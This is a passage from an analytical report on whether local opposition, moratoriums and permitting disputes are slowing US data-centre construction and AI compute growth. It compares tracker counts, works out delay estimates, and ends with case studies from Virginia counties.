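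So far, American developers have had plenty of choice about where to build. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, argues in *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* that the money moves elsewhere when a community rejects a project. State rules differ enough to make moving worthwhile. Holbrook and colleagues note that the same gas plant may need only a standard registration in one state but three separate approvals in another. xAI built its Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, a few hundred metres from the border, and put the power plant on the Mississippi side, where regulators let turbines run for up to a year without an air permit.

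Moving abroad is harder on a large scale. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would take up about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. These countries could each host a few large campuses but couldn't absorb most of the American build-out. The Gulf states have energy, land and governments that want the business. Arab News' *AI infrastructure under scrutiny*, an opinion piece by an industry consultant, says the main worry there is physical security, since recent conflicts have made data centres look like possible targets.

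A developer can also rent computing capacity. Capacity available at short notice costs $50 billion a year per gigawatt, at least four times what Pandey and colleagues thought an AI cloud could earn. A developer that can make $100 billion from it will still profit.

Competition makes all of these options more attractive. Suppose a developer accepts a year's delay to save $4 billion. Many of its customers will go to a rival because they want a better model now. The industry loses less than the developer does, because much of the developer's lost revenue goes to other AI companies. Each company therefore has reason to spend more on avoiding a delay than the delay would cost the industry. If obstruction slowed every company equally, none would lose customers to the others, but each would still gain by escaping it first.

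### Which companies drop out first

Some costs of a dispute are about the same for large and small projects. If lawyers, studies and hearings cost $50 million, they add 0.1 percent to the price of a one-gigawatt campus costing $50 billion. They add 5 percent to the price of a 20-megawatt data centre, which would cost $1 billion at the same price per megawatt. A large company can also work on several sites at once and carry on if one town refuses, while a small developer may have only one site.

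On-site power widens the gap. Lenders want a customer with good credit before they finance a plant. The customer wants a believable opening date before it signs, and the developer can't offer one until it has put down deposits on the equipment. Holbrook and colleagues think this circle blocks many projects. A hyperscaler can break it by paying the deposits itself. National Law Review's *Data Center Development Faces a New Reality as Public Scrutiny Grows* likewise predicts that tighter lending will favour established developers with strong backers. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's influence, has argued that companies that already run cloud businesses can bear the cost of large models better than smaller competitors can.

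If smaller data-centre companies give up, that is a bad result for anyone who wants to slow the most advanced AI, because the chips and power equipment they would have bought go to someone else, quite possibly a company that trains frontier models. Holbrook and colleagues already see a second-hand market in turbines from failed projects.

Rules with a size threshold have the opposite effect. New York's pause has a 50-megawatt threshold, so it spares small operators and delays the large campuses that frontier developers need. Concentration might make a later rule change easier because a government would have fewer companies to inspect, but each company would have more to spend on lobbying.

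### How far finite costs can slow a rich industry

Grace argued that a finite cost can still matter to a rich company, because the money has to come from somewhere. She also argued that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people commonly suppose, and gave the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone.

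Penicillin is not much like AI in 2026, however. It was enormously valuable to patients, but no rich companies were racing to produce it in the 1930s. Its history shows that a valuable technology can sit unused because nobody has started work on it, but it is much weaker evidence that a modest obstacle can slow an industry already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Grace's general point is still arithmetically correct. If campuses become 8 percent more expensive, a company with a fixed budget can buy about 7 percent less capacity. If every developer faced this constraint, and capacity would otherwise have doubled each year, the industry would run a little over a month behind schedule. This delay is small, and companies can avoid it by raising their budgets, as they did in 2026.

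But they can't keep doing so as easily. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for capex. The four hyperscalers had a combined $62 billion of it over the twelve months to September 2026, 70 percent less than a year before, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. A costly dispute only lowers a company's profits while it has cash to spare, but once that cash is gone, the company must borrow, sell shares or build less. Grace's reply becomes stronger as the companies get closer to running out of spare cash.

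### What money cannot buy quickly

A developer that wants its own power plant has to wait for the equipment. Pandey and colleagues reported at the end of 2025 that gas turbines based on jet engines took 18 to 36 months to arrive, and smaller piston engines 15 to 24 months. Turbine blades need special nickel alloys that are hard to produce, and some include a metal whose export China restricts. Transformers also have long waits, as described earlier.

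A rich developer can still get turbines sooner, as xAI did by renting truck-mounted ones instead of ordering new ones. But when one company buys an earlier place in the queue, another has to wait longer, and the total number of turbines stays the same until the factories expand. They are now expanding, and Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres in September 2026, up from 12 a year earlier. An equipment shortage can therefore hold back the whole industry for a few years while barely affecting the richest companies.

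On-site power also gives residents something new to contest, because the plant needs an air permit. Getting one can take a year or more, even in Texas. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year usually needs a full review, with modelling of local air quality and at least 30 days for public comment. Developers can avoid the full review by accepting a legal limit on fuel or running hours, or by choosing cleaner equipment. Oracle chose cleaner equipment at Project Jupiter, where permit delays led it to switch to fuel cells.

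A council's consent is harder to buy than a turbine, because a council that opposes a project isn't offering its approval for sale. Even closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, doesn't always win a council over. The Iceotope article lists several places that turned away projects that included it. In one of them, North Tonawanda in New York, the underlying problem was noise. Regulators may also set terms that a company can't bargain down. Arab News reports that Wisconsin is requiring Oracle to post about $7 billion in collateral, which the company has to raise but doesn't spend, to protect households if it fails to pay for the power system built to serve it.

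A company can have enough money and still not get computing capacity on time. Microsoft planned to spend $50 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Microsoft attributed the shortfall to suppliers delivering some of its rented computing capacity late.

Goldman Sachs expects only about 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 to open on schedule, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. Local bans can't explain most of the delay. They were holding up only 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027.

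### Whether delay could frighten investors

Dave Karpf, who writes about the history of predictions about digital technology, thinks friction could work without blocking much capacity. He was replying to a column by David Wallace-Wells, who called data centres a distraction and doubted that fighting them would curb the power of a few technology companies. Karpf calls the local disputes a "bankshot", after the billiards shot that reaches its target off a cushion.

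In Karpf's account, investors keep funding AI because it seems inevitable and imminent. AI companies sustain that impression with a steady flow of product demonstrations, benchmark results and confident predictions. Local opposition slows construction, so the announcements come less often and investors begin to doubt. The boom ends, the companies lose much of their political influence, and the public gets more say over how AI is developed. If Karpf is right, the companies' dependence on huge investments is a weakness, because investors can lose confidence.

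The link between buildings and announcements is doubtful, because a developer with a late campus can ration its customers before it delays a model.

Slower building might even reassure investors, whose main worry in the autumn of 2026 was that the companies were spending too much. Large technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 13 percent after it reported negative free cash flow and slower growth in its search business. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* notes that Microsoft's shares barely moved after it spent less than planned and still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow. Obstruction also keeps computing power scarce, which raises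 the rent on existing data centres. It could prolong the boom by making it harder for companies to build more than they can sell.

The same news from Microsoft did hurt CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing power to it. Shares in each fell by about 5 percent in after-hours trading. Investors were already worried that rising interest rates would make borrowing too expensive for such companies, and that lenders might pull out. A single evening's trading proves little, but the reaction makes sense, because a company that borrows to build must pay interest whether or not its data centre has opened.

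Whether Karpf's argument works therefore depends on whose money is at risk. The four largest hyperscalers could keep building through a long loss of confidence. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion on their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, from a Turkish financial site. They reduced payouts to shareholders before reducing construction. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash. Without outside money, they could still spend around $1 trillion, more than in 2026. But that estimate assumes that their customers keep paying, and some of their largest customers are AI developers that need new funding.

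Oracle is more exposed. It is the only one of the five big hyperscalers without large cash reserves, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. OpenAI has signed contracts worth more than $150 billion with Oracle for two campuses, in Texas and New Mexico, that will run on their own power plants. If one of them opened a year late, Oracle would wait a year for much of that income, and its lenders might ask for stricter terms on the next project. Anthropic has some protection because Google guarantees some of Anthropic's sites with its own balance sheet, as Latitude Media's *Inside the AI power wars* explains. Late campuses could most plausibly worry lenders and lead to cancelled expansions at companies like Oracle and CoreWeave.

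Lenders now take local opposition into account, but they still want to finance data centres. Bankers told Reuters that they look closely at community support and lean towards projects in states that welcome data centres, according to La Nación's *Crece la oposición en EE.UU. por la construcción de centros de datos*. Crosman (2026), in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash*, found that the opposition was changing how the big banks manage risk without slowing them down. For now, this probably makes contested projects harder to finance and displaces money to places with less opposition.

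A crash would not stop construction at once, because companies have already committed to so much spending. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. The data centres and chips would still exist, and the richest companies could buy them cheaply from those that failed. But a crash that cut investment for several years would slow the growth of compute, which would delay AI far more than a one-off loss of a few campuses. Local opposition is unlikely to cause such a crash by itself, though it could contribute to one if investors were already close to losing confidence for other reasons.

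## How many data centres have been blocked or delayed

Two sets of figures on local opposition to American data centres seem to contradict each other. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. That autumn, SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoriums against individual projects and expected the moratoriums to delay only three, Tom's Hardware reported.

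Both can be right, because they measure different things. Data Center Watch adds up the announced value of proposals, many of which were years from opening or might never have been funded. SemiAnalysis counts only the capacity it expects developers to finish.

### Counts of disputed projects

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers roughly the two years to March 2025. It lists $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. A project counts as blocked if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition. It counts as delayed if opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and describes itself as a consulting firm that helps clients spot political risks to large projects.

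The report lists only 16 projects, and a few large ones make up most of the totals. A proposal in Arizona that the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024 accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion blocked. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second proposal as a separate project, so the $14 billion stays in the blocked total. A $24.7 billion project in Virginia makes up more than half of the delayed total.

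At least three of the ten delayed projects had won over the local council or board by the time the report came out. One of them, a data centre that GI Partners planned in Santa Clara, California, had been delayed by five months. The report values it at $79 million, which is what GI Partners paid for the property.

In *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* (Egan, 2026), Data Center Watch's lead researcher, Miquel Vila, says his team tracked one affected project in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Developers cancelled 31 of the 48 and delayed the other 17. Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* dates much of this rise to the second quarter of 2025, when opponents blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion.

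Press reports give the total for 2025 as either $152 billion or $156 billion. Both figures come from the same page of Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated*, which doesn't explain the difference. Vila used the higher figure in interviews, and Fortune (2026) repeated it.

Other press mistakes matter more. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* reported that the number of projects in the first quarter of 2026 matched the total for 2025, but there were 75 in that quarter and 48 in all of 2025. The dollar value was closer, at about 83 percent of the 2025 total. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* described all of the first-quarter projects in a headline as "successfully blocked", although the count includes projects that were only delayed.

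Data Center Watch's total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), this was still more than half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter. The group does not seem to have published a third-quarter total by the end of November, but two other trackers have.

Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren 2026) puts the investment halted in the quarter at $64 billion, which matches Data Center Watch's first total only by coincidence. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news site Heatmap, found that about $130 billion was cancelled in the third quarter and at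 least $260 billion since January (Random Lengths News 2026, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*). Heatmap thinks even these figures are too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
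| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $152 or $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| TechSpot, from Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Random Lengths News, from Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion |
| Johnson and McLaren | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

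Adding up the rows could count some projects twice, even when the rows come from a single source. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check whether a project it counted as delayed in one quarter appears again as blocked in the next.

The trackers agree more closely about 2025. Vila counts 31 cancellations, and Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counts at least 25 among nearly 100 projects that met some opposition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) adds that the cancelled projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. Early the next year, Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) suggested that 2026 could set another record. It had identified four cancellations since January and four more projects that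 were unlikely to go ahead. Public opposition played a key role in each.

Egan's employer, Industrial Info Resources, has a broader list, with 186 delayed or cancelled projects among those due to start construction between 2025 and 2027. That is almost four times Data Center Watch's number for 2025, but the projects are worth only $97.7 billion in total. They average about $0.5 billion each, compared with more than $3 billion for those on Data Center Watch's list.

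All of these totals cover only the United States. Data Center Watch began tracking disputes in Europe, Australia and South Africa in 2026, but its headline totals still leave out other countries. They therefore omit cases such as Finland, where The Week reports that Google halted work on two data centres after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

### The SemiAnalysis audit

SemiAnalysis analysts, with help from AI research agents, compared more than 400 local measures in 17 states with the records of thousands of projects, and posted the results on X. Projects in places with pauses totalled about 21 gigawatts. The analysts expected 2.3 gigawatts of this to be delayed, 1.5 because of local moratoriums and 0.8 because of New York's state pause.

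So almost 90 percent of the capacity in these places escaped. On SemiAnalysis' account, a moratorium postpones a data centre only if it passes all of these tests:

- It covers the parcel of land on which the developer wants to build.
- It is in force, rather than proposed or expired.
- It overlaps with the months in which the project needs an approval. Moratoriums don't revoke permits that a developer already holds, and a short one may end before the developer has to apply.
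- It applies to the planned use in a way that the developer can't work around.

Even then, a lawsuit or a late transformer may already have set the opening date.

A count of moratoriums can overstate how much construction they block. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), an inventory of the pauses, found that 34 Michigan communities had adopted one by April. SemiAnalysis counted 45 by September, but found that they affected practically none of the capacity it expected. Google, for instance, was planning a campus on industrial land already zoned for data processing. Brownsville, Texas, had removed the site of SpaceX's planned data centre from its city limits, so its moratorium didn't apply there.

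NorthPoint fared worse in Pennsylvania. A township adopted its pause before the company had applied for a special exception, which is permission for a use that zoning allows only case by case. The local decision was delayed into 2027, though NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

The audit's total of 2.3 gigawatts leaves out a pause on environmental permits in Texas, which has far more planned capacity than New York. It also covers only moratoriums, so it excludes projects that Data Center Watch would list because a council refused to rezone a single plot or a developer gave up after an angry hearing. SemiAnalysis says that its overall forecast has "barely moved over the last 12 months", and lost projects should lower that forecast whatever stopped them. But the forecast includes only projects that the firm already considered likely, so losing other projects would not lower it.

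Outsiders can't check the audit project by project because SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data. It advertises its *Datacenter Industry Model* as a workbook covering more than 5,000 facilities. The firm gains if investors believe its forecast is steadier and better informed than free ones. Data Center Watch has the opposite incentive, since clients who fear local opposition have more reason to hire it.

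An estimate from Rystad Energy, another research firm, supports the audit's general scale and fills part of the gap on Texas. Its *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) counts a project as delayed if it starts up at least three months late. Texas lifted its permit pause in November, but the incoming governor has promised another. Rystad expects about 1 gigawatt of delays nationwide if Texas has no new pause, and about 3 gigawatts if a new one lasts until September 2027, or 7 if agencies are slow to issue permits afterwards. If the pauses last a further year, it expects more than 10 gigawatts.

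### Announced dollars and finished buildings

The trackers mostly report dollars, which are hard to convert into capacity because a developer's announced price may cover the building alone or include the chips its tenant will install. Data Center Watch's first report lists a 300-megawatt project in Virginia at $3 billion and a 50-megawatt one at $500 million, which are both $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $44 billion with servers included. The $130 billion from the first quarter of 2026 could therefore mean 13 gigawatts at the lower price or about 3 at the higher one.

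Many of the proposals would have failed even without opposition. Rystad counts 300 gigawatts of American capacity announced for 2027–2030 but expects developers to build only 121. Bernstein analysts consider about 35 percent of the planned pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*.

Some announced data centres show little sign of being built. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes Data City, a Texas campus that was supposed to open its first 300 megawatts in 2026 and eventually reach 5 gigawatts. Satellite images showed no progress, and the developer's website had little more than a contact button.

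Duplicate requests further inflate the pipeline. The investment bank Jefferies found that developers often ask several utilities for a connection at once, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД*. One planned data centre can therefore appear in several forecasts. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 of the more than 410 gigawatts of connection requests in Texas in April 2026 as "phantom" demand from data centres that nobody will build.

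Cancellations mostly affect projects that were less certain to be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, argue that opposition often stops projects that are only rezoning proposals but rarely slows financed projects already under way. They consider a project fairly secure once it has at least two of land, a source of power and permits. Most of the cancelled projects had no equipment on order. The main exception they give is Oracle's Project Jupiter, which they now expect to get its first power in 2029.

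Large developers also treat any one site as replaceable. They hold land in several places and often withdraw before a formal vote, so that other counties can't point to a public rejection. They then move to a place with less opposition or file a modified design. Trackers record the withdrawal as a cancellation, though the company may still end up with as much capacity as it had planned.

An early proposal with no equipment on order can still matter, since every finished data centre was once at that stage. Cloudburst, another Texas developer, announced a 1.2-gigawatt campus in February 2025 with an opening date that Knuhtsen and colleagues call unrealistic. It broke ground that November, and in April 2026 the county approved a project worth more than $10 billion. If the county had refused, SemiAnalysis' forecast for 2026 would hardly have changed, but the United States might have lost a campus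 that would have opened later.

Timing explains much of the remaining gap. Of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027, 22 already have buildings under construction, and most of the rest has financing and site work under way. Rejecting a rezoning in 2026 can't affect this capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a data centre can take more than four years to open after the developer buys the land, so many of the projects cancelled in 2026 would have opened roughly between 2028 and 2030. The effect on those years will depend on how many other proposals remain to replace the cancelled ones. Rystad expects developers to finish only 49 of the 191 gigawatts planned for 2029 and 2030, so there are plenty at present.

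### How many projects are late in 2026

There is a separate dispute over the claim that half of the data centres due in 2026 would be late or never open, which comes from the data firm Sightline Climate. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported Sightline's finding that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction. Little of this was likely to open by December, given normal building times. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that 140 projects were planned, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, about 5 gigawatts of which were under construction. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent to be delayed or cancelled.

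Jefferies counted a larger total of 24 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026. It also found that only half of that, 12 gigawatts, was under construction.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the claim. They think Sightline's list consists mainly of large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed, and omits much of what hyperscalers are building. Their satellite images showed that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. In the six months to June, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5 percent for leased sites.

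Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree partly because they measure lateness against different dates. Sightline uses the developer's announced date. SemiAnalysis uses its own forecasts, which had already put many projects in 2028 or later because it never believed their announced dates. If a newcomer promised a campus for 2026 and finished it in 2028, it would be two years late by Sightline's measure and on time by SemiAnalysis'. SemiAnalysis' method is better for judging whether compute will grow more slowly than expected, provided that its forecasts are as good as it claims.

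More than a quarter of the 110 data centre projects due in 2025 were late, according to Sightline, yet nearly 6 gigawatts came online that year, a record. Sightline's database listed only nine cancelled projects in February 2026.

Even when a project is late, opposition is often a minor cause. Rystad finds that slow construction pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year, much more than the moratoriums do. Only 16 percent of the planned capacity it expects developers to build still needs approval. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a data centre in New Jersey whose developer promised the first 50 megawatts in four months. It took 10 or 11 months because suppliers were late and installation was slow, not because neighbours opposed it.

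A shortage of electricity may delay data centres in Santa Clara for much longer than the five months GI Partners lost there. The Los Angeles Times' *Data centers in Silicon Valley stand empty, awaiting power* (2025) found two new data centres in the city that might sit unused for years because the utility couldn't supply them. One of the developers had applied to build in 2019. The utility doesn't expect to finish upgrading its network until 2028, and if GI Partners needs the same upgrade, the council's decision may not have changed its opening date. SemiAnalysis estimates that spare capacity for new users across the American grid is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

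Data Center Watch warns in its first report that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies them, because grid capacity, regulation and the market also matter. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, describes a developer in Wake County, North Carolina, that withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt campus. Residents had protested against it for months, but the developer cited changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction. The residents may have caused those changes, or the project may have been in trouble anyway.

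New terms for grid connections will make the causes even harder to separate. From January 2027, Virginia will require large users to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A developer with no tenant might abandon a one-gigawatt proposal rather than post up to $1.5 billion. If neighbours had also organised against it, a tracker could easily attribute the cancellation to their opposition.

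### Projects that nobody proposes

None of these counts include data centres that companies didn't propose because they expected opposition. Archie Hall of *The Economist*, who visited Michigan and Ohio, said the moratoriums were for now "much more bark than bite". He saw more risk in their effect on new projects, but guessed that they would affect where companies build more than whether they build.

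There is some evidence that opposition now starts early enough to have this effect. Data Center Watch found places where residents organised in response to rumours, before anyone had filed a plan. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that hyperscalers drop many sites without announcing it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these sites they would have built without opposition.

Counting construction starts avoids part of the problem, because it measures what developers start building, regardless of what they announced or withdrew. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to date starts, counting a building when its foundations and steel appear. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, down 28 percent from a record 11.7 in the second. The number of new buildings fell from 96 to 65.

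That could be an early sign of deterrence, but the evidence is weak. Construction starts in the third quarter were still 55 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025, and in October developers started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly figure on record. Three buildings made up more than a third of October's total, so a few weeks' difference in one company's schedule can change the national figure. At the time of the analysis, 58 gigawatts were under construction, almost as much as the 65 already operating. If opposition is deterring many new projects, starts should fall clearly in 2027 and 2028, and openings should fall a year or two later.

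### The delay in weeks

The simplest way to convert a shortfall into a delay is to divide the missing capacity by the rate at which developers usually add it. At 38 gigawatts a year, a shortfall of 2.3 gigawatts is a delay of about three weeks. The delay formula given earlier produces a similar result when applied to total American capacity.

| Case | Missing capacity | Capacity added in a year | Approximate delay |
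|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis' audit and forecast | 2.3 GW | 38 GW | 3 weeks |
| Same shortfall, slower building (Jefferies) | 2.3 GW | 15–20 GW | 6–8 weeks |
| New Texas pause to September 2027 (Rystad) | 3 GW | 36 GW | 4 weeks |
| Same pause, slow permits afterwards (Rystad) | 7 GW | 36 GW | 10 weeks |
| Pauses last another year (Rystad) | 10 GW | 36 GW | 14 weeks |

The second row uses the 15–20 gigawatts a year that Jefferies considers realistic. Jefferies regards forecasts of 40 gigawatts a year for 2027 and 2028 as almost fantasy, so it would presumably doubt SemiAnalysis' figure of 38 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis counts only the power available to computing equipment, while Rystad counts the power of the whole facility, including cooling.

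None of these rows includes cancelled projects. Heatmap's $260 billion of cancelled projects would be about 6 gigawatts at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, which includes servers, or 26 gigawatts at $10 billion per gigawatt for buildings alone. Bernstein estimates that 35 percent of the whole pipeline is credible. If the same share of the cancelled projects was credible, the loss would be about 2 to 9 gigawatts. At the pace SemiAnalysis gives, developers would make that up in three weeks to three months. The true effect is probably nearer the bottom of this range or below it, because developers will replace some of the cancelled sites and because opponents have mostly stopped projects with weak prospects. But if most of the cancelled projects belonged to strong companies with no other site, the range would be too low.

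These delays affect American data-centre capacity as a whole, which also runs ordinary websites and business software. A frontier developer can outbid many other users for what remains, and much of the world's capacity is in other countries. The delays could still matter to one company if they affected a site it was relying on. OpenAI ran its whole business on 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, less than the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected the moratoriums to delay.

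Most of the shortfall should also be temporary. In Rystad's worst case, the United States would have 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177, and most of the delayed ones would be running by the end of 2030.

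## How individual data-centre disputes played out

Even if local opposition delays the country's data centres by only a few weeks overall, it can stop one company from building a whole campus. Individual cases show how that happens and whether the developer then builds somewhere else. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because reporters prefer to cover disputes rather than routine approvals. Stafford County, Virginia, had approved five data centre projects by June 2026, according to Potomac Local, a regional news site. Its first refusal, that December, is more newsworthy than any of those approvals.

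### Amazon's campus in Loudoun County

In February 2026 Amazon bought a 122-acre campus in Ashburn, Virginia, from George Washington University for $427 million. It planned to build four data centres there, with more than 800,000 square feet of floor space in total. Ashburn is in Loudoun County, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. A few years earlier, Amazon might not have needed a vote to build there. According to ServerNews, the county treated data centres much like offices for about 25 years. Developers could build them "by right", meaning without a public decision, wherever the zoning allowed offices. The county's Board of Supervisors ended this in March 2025, according to D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*. A developer now needs a special exception, which requires a staff review, public hearings and a final vote by the board.

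County officials opposed Amazon's plan from the start. In March Buddy Rizer, the county's head of economic development, said that Amazon could not build by right and that he didn't expect the board to approve the project. He also pointed out that the land lacked suitable power lines for a data centre, as WTOP's *Loudoun County will fight to keep Amazon data center off just-sold GW* (2026) reports. Amazon applied anyway in July. County staff then advised the board that the existing zoning did not allow data centres as the main use of the campus, according to ServerNews' *Amazon отозвала заявку на строительство кампуса ЦОД в Вирджинии*. Amazon read the zoning differently and could have gone to court.

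Amazon and the county made a deal, which the county board's chair, Phyllis Randall, announced on 20 October. Potomac Local's *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus* (2026) sets out the terms. Amazon will withdraw its application and give up any legal action over the site. It will donate 25 acres, worth about $65 million, for an arts centre and a sports hall, and pay $5 million into the county's housing fund. It will also have the rest of the land rezoned for housing and other uses, in a type of district that bars data centres even by special exception. In return, the county will fast-track the rezoning.

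Josh Weissman, who runs Amazon's data centre development, said the company preferred a shared plan to "costly litigation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*, which draws on the Washington Post. FOX 5 DC's *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus* reports that he also said Amazon probably would not, in hindsight, have bought the campus for data centres.

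The land and the housing payment come to $70 million, but Amazon may have lost more than that. The county's valuation is equivalent to $2.6 million an acre. If the remaining 97 acres are worth the same, Amazon has spent $432 million and kept land worth $252 million, a loss of about $180 million. The four largest hyperscalers together spent that much on capital expenditure roughly every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

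Loudoun has permanently avoided these four data centres, but the effect on Amazon's computing capacity is probably small. The university had the right to stay on the campus for up to five years, and the site still needed a power supply, so the data centres might not have opened before 2030. That gives Amazon plenty of time to build the same capacity elsewhere, and in 2024 it owned more than 20 other parcels of land in the county.

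### Loudoun's pause

The supervisors had planned to vote on a wider pause on the day of the Amazon deal, but Randall postponed the vote so that staff could check whether the pause was legal. They approved it on 17 November with one vote against. ServerNews explains that the pause lasts twelve months from 15 September, so only ten remained when it was approved. It expects the board to need several months after the pause to work through the backlog of applications.

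Press accounts differ on what the pause stops. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County board approves 10-month pause on new data center applications* describes a halt to new applications. Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026) describes a narrower pause in which developers may still apply and staff keep reviewing applications, but the supervisors put off most final hearings and votes. If that is right, the pause could delay projects that are ready for a vote by a year, while those at an early stage may lose little time.

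The pause also covers substations, which lower the voltage of grid power for data centres. A developer that still has the right to build a data centre may need the board's permission for its substation. Of the 33 applications before the county, 23 include a substation.

### How a hearing becomes a refusal

A large campus usually needs several approvals, and the refusal of any one can stop it. In three separate votes in December, Stafford's supervisors declined to amend the county's long-term land-use plan for the Potomac Creek data centre, to rezone the land from agriculture to heavy industry, and to permit a substation. This account comes from *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac Creek Applications* (Eastland, 2026), written by a local opponent of data centres.

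An advisory commission normally considers the plans before the supervisors do. Potomac Local's *Stafford Planning Commission recommends denial of 11 data center applications* (2026) describes a hearing on a much larger project, with about 9 million square feet of data centres on 1,400 acres. The developer, Peterson Companies, had already cut the project by 2 million square feet. It promised to cool the data centres with reclaimed water, restore streams and keep some trees. County staff confirmed the developer's estimate that tax revenue would level off at about $193 million. After a hearing that lasted into the early morning, the commissioners voted 4–3 to recommend refusal, partly because the county would lose forest. The supervisors can ignore the recommendation, but the developer has to wait for them to schedule another hearing.

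Data centre approvals can be overturned in court. In Prince William County, Virginia, Compass and QTS planned to build the Digital Gateway, which would have been the largest data centre corridor in the world. WTOP's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026) gives its size as 37 data centres on more than 2,100 acres. Residents and preservationists sued in January 2024, and the courts eventually voided the zoning approvals because of a mistake over newspaper notices, an issue unrelated to power, noise or AI.

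The last of these rulings came on 31 March 2026, more than two years after the suit began. By then the county had spent $1.72 million on the case, and two weeks later its supervisors voted unanimously to stop defending the project, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) reported in May that Compass had abandoned its plans but QTS was still fighting in court, although the headline of WTOP's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026) had said that the developers had given up.

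The Digital Gateway dispute blocked a project far larger than Amazon's in Loudoun, and the developers got no settlement. But the residents won only because of a procedural mistake, which other counties can avoid by checking their notices.

### The Texas pauses

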